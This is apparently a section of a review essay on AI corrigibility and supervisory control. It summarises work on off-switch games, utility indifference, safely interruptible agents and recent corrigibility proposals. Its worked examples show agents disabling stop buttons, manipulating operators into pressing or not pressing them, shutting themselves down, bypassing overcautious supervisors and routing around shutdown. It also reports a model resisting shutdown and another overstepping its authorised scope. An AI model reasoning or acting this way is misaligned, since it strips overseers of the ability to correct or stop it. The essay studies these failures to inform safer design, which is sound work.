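Shi and DiFranzo argue that records can replace accountability. For example, the principal may have a complete log of forwarded manuscripts, while the collaborator whose work leaked has never heard of the log and has nobody to complain to. Similarly, a confirmation that appears after the agent has made a payment records the user's consent too late to matter.

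Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample behind these numbers isn't representative. The audit shows that outsiders can learn much more about what agents do than about how anyone would correct them, but companies may have good ways to stop or repair an action without describing them in public.

Baum and colleagues answer the objection about illusory control with three features of their framework. First, the agenda gives reasons, which makes it easier to distinguish from a form filled in for a regulator. Second, inspection has to compare patterns of conduct with the agenda, so storing records isn't enough. Third, the principal remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. Baum and colleagues admit that these features don't prevent an illusion of control, and claim only that they make one identifiable.

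Even that is somewhat optimistic, because somebody has to look for the illusion, and an organisation that trusts its own paperwork has little reason to. An agenda full of sincere, well-argued reasons could also have no effect on the agent. Someone could detect this by changing the agenda and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes, but not by reading the agenda more closely. An outsider could also plant a few violations in the agent's records and count how many the principal finds on Friday, much as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands to test its human reviewers.

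Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review. For the university, that would mean testing its agent and its admissions officer together before they handled real applications. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it doesn't specify how to test this.

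## Does supervisory control need an agent that accepts correction?

Stopping the machine has so far been the simplest part of supervision. When the operator of the Superman arm pressed the stop button, the arm stopped. Human factors researchers study whether a person will notice a problem, understand it and act in time, and they assume that the machine has no stake in the outcome. An autopilot gains nothing by staying on, and TIGER's agents are designed to cooperate.

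Alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, drops this assumption. It considers agents that plan ahead and may find that a stop button stands between them and their goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such an agent meets at least four requirements:

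- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

Soares and colleagues accepted that people could simply stop and modify the AI systems of 2015, but were concerned about later systems that would be capable enough to interfere.

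### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose an agent gets one point for each box it packs and nothing for anything else. It could pack 100 boxes today, but there is a 20% chance that the operator will switch it off before it starts, so its expected score is 80. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as packing five boxes, its expected score rises to 95. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off.

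Telling the agent that its goal is a mistake doesn't help. If the operator really wanted careful packing, a corrected agent would pack fewer boxes, which scores low under its current goal, so the agent would have a reason to prevent the correction.

An obvious remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down, but Soares and colleagues show that the bonus has to be just right. In an invented example, a normal day is worth 10 points, the operator presses the button half the time, and the agent gets a bonus of *c* if it shuts down when told. The agent can also influence the operator, which costs it one point on days when it keeps working:

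| Agent's choice | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press less likely | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press more likely | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If the bonus is below 7.75, the agent does best by discouraging the operator from pressing the button. Above 10.25, it does best by encouraging a press, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Between these values, it leaves the operator alone. This safe range shrinks as influencing the operator takes less effort, and if it takes none, only a bonus of exactly 10 is safe.

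In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making the agent indifferent to whether people use the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the bonus adjusts so that the agent's expected score is always the same whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then obeys the button and won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press. But this version has two serious faults.

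One problem is that the agent has no incentive to make new machines obey the stop button. Suppose it writes software for construction equipment, and making the equipment respond to the button takes a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the equipment would be after someone pressed the button, because the bonus makes up for any loss.

The other fault is that the bonus can give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points when the button is unpressed, and the bonus raises the value of a press to 10 as well. Since 10 is more than 5, the agent builds the arm and shuts itself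 down whenever the coin lands tails.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start with a different kind of agent, one that tries to get the best result for a human but isn't sure what she wants. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The three options then have these expected values:

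- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The agent should defer to the operator. If she switches it off, the agent can infer that its proposed action was bad, so being off is the better outcome by the agent's own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

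Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2, the value of acting, only while *e* is below 0.4. The limit gets stricter as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Defer only if her error rate is below |
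|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An agent has less reason to defer when it is more confident in its own judgment or when its supervisor is less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes appropriate. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

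But the agent may be overconfident. Some agents that succeeded on 22% of their tasks predicted that they would succeed on 77%. In this game, an agent that overconfident would bypass a supervisor who is wrong a quarter of the time, because it would value acting at 5.4 and deferring at 5.2. The actual values would be −5.6 for acting and −0.3 for deferring.

The value of deferring also depends on which kind of mistake the supervisor makes. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the supervisor approves 86% of bad actions but never stops a good one, deferring is worth 2.56 in the original example, 0.56 more than acting. If she instead stops 86% of good actions but never approves a bad one, deferring is worth only 0.84. The agent therefore has a reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor but not a careless one. This assumes, as the game does, that asking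 doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting for the careless supervisor reduces it by more than 0.56, the agent does better to act alone.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more readily but is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

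### If the agent's picture of the human is wrong

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is not uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

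Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this worry with a numerical example. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which.

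There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent reads −50 as +54. A faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or more in every case, so it takes that action whatever she says. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in all other cases, the average would still be −0.6.

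Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey. If the agent is faulty, it interprets the command as weak evidence about which good outcome to expect, and carries on.

The result improves if programmers hard-code the agent to obey. The supervisor can order the safe action, then shut the agent down if it takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent will take a route where the shutdown command is unavailable if there is one, and the average then falls below zero again.

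The theorem about deferring to a rational human is still correct, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs about her goals are sound. People need a stop button most when that assumption fails. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even if the rest of the agent is badly wrong. The agent should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

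An enforcement point, such as a guard in KAoS, can block an action without the agent's cooperation, but only if the action passes through it. The more ways an agent can find to carry out a task, the more its supervisor depends on the agent having no reason to look for one that avoids the guard.

### If each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth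 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she must answer without knowing which code it has. She does best by refusing on version 1.0, where running the unknown code is worth −1 on average, and approving on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

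The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the assistant has the right goal and the user is perfectly rational, the assistant should sometimes act without her approval.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could always make the best decision, for an average of 2, and it could always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes make it optimal for the agent to defer less.

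Their model treats running legacy code without asking the same as disabling an off switch, although most users would object much more to the second. It still describes a familiar problem with approval prompts. A developer who sees a one-line command knows her own system but may not know what the command does, while the agent may understand the command but not her system.

### Agents that learn from being interrupted

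An agent can also learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even in good weather, though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

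In their solution, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings, so the robot's records look as though it had chosen to stop. They also require a learning algorithm that isn't misled by these forced choices.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both store an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. If *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation and γ a discount on later rewards, the targets are:

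- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns no reward in itself. Ignoring the discount and everything after this trip, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the 1, even if a person then stops the robot, so it values going outside at 1, which is more than sorting is worth. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when a person stops the robot. Its estimate settles around 0.5, which is less than sorting is worth, so the robot stays inside.

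Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns the value of what the agent actually does, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. They also give a safely interruptible version of Sarsa, which updates its estimate after an interruption using an action the agent might have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

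*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the guarantee is asymptotic and holds only for particular algorithms. It therefore describes what the agent learns in the long run, not how it behaves on a given day. The agent also has to keep exploring, so the button can't work every time at first. For one very general agent, Orseau and Armstrong let a press take effect with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*. After a million steps, about 7% of presses would still do nothing, which few operators would accept.

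They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this way. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

Even a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this is a problem when interruptions are scheduled, such as an hour of maintenance every night, because the agent should leave its work in a safe state.

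### Recent attempts to build corrigibility in

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose it can either do a job worth 10, or spend effort worth 1 on blocking the operator's updates and then do the job. The prediction for doing the job directly is 10, because it already assumes that no update will arrive. The prediction for blocking updates first is 9, because blocking takes effort and brings no further benefit. The agent therefore does the job without blocking updates.

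The agent must also be *myopic*, meaning it pursues this target at each step without planning to raise later targets. Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the method in their prompt. The prompt experiments suggest that a model can follow such a rule, but not that training would reliably give it the goal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the game with private information. It proves that its design is corrigible in a single round and bounds the chance of a violation over longer periods if the agent's learning and planning errors are small. Carey's sign error wasn't small, so this kind of guarantee probably wouldn't cover it.

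Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins in a grid world and could extend the game by reaching a button. The trained agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but chose between the shorter and longer games roughly at random.

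Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent perform much worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an indifferent agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Hudson claims to avoid this loss, at least compared with other corrigible goals.

### How much does a supervisor need?

Thorstad also doubts that the theory shows shutdown to be as hard as people fear. An agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that can outweigh its reasons to keep running. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. He thinks the experiments on current models are too limited to settle the question because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance to shutdown in a leading study. One model in that study still often resisted.

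This reply is strongest for the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind, where the request is emphatic and the reason for it is obvious. But everyday supervision consists mostly of small corrections. If a research leader tells her email agent to stop declining students, the agent has little evidence of a disaster, but she still needs it to comply.

A supervisor also needs the agent to stay within the authority she gave it before she intervenes. OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model in September 2026 after tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. An agent can overstep its authority and still stop when told to, so this failure differs from resisting shutdown. But a supervisor who relies on the agent to ask for approval can't correct an action it never brings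 to her.

Corrigibility adds nothing for a machine like the Superman arm, which can't affect its own stop button. An agent that writes software, starts other agents and chooses how to reach a goal may be able to get around a control in many ways that nobody planned for. Its supervisor can use enforcement points to block the ways she knows about, but she depends on how the agent responds to correction for the rest.
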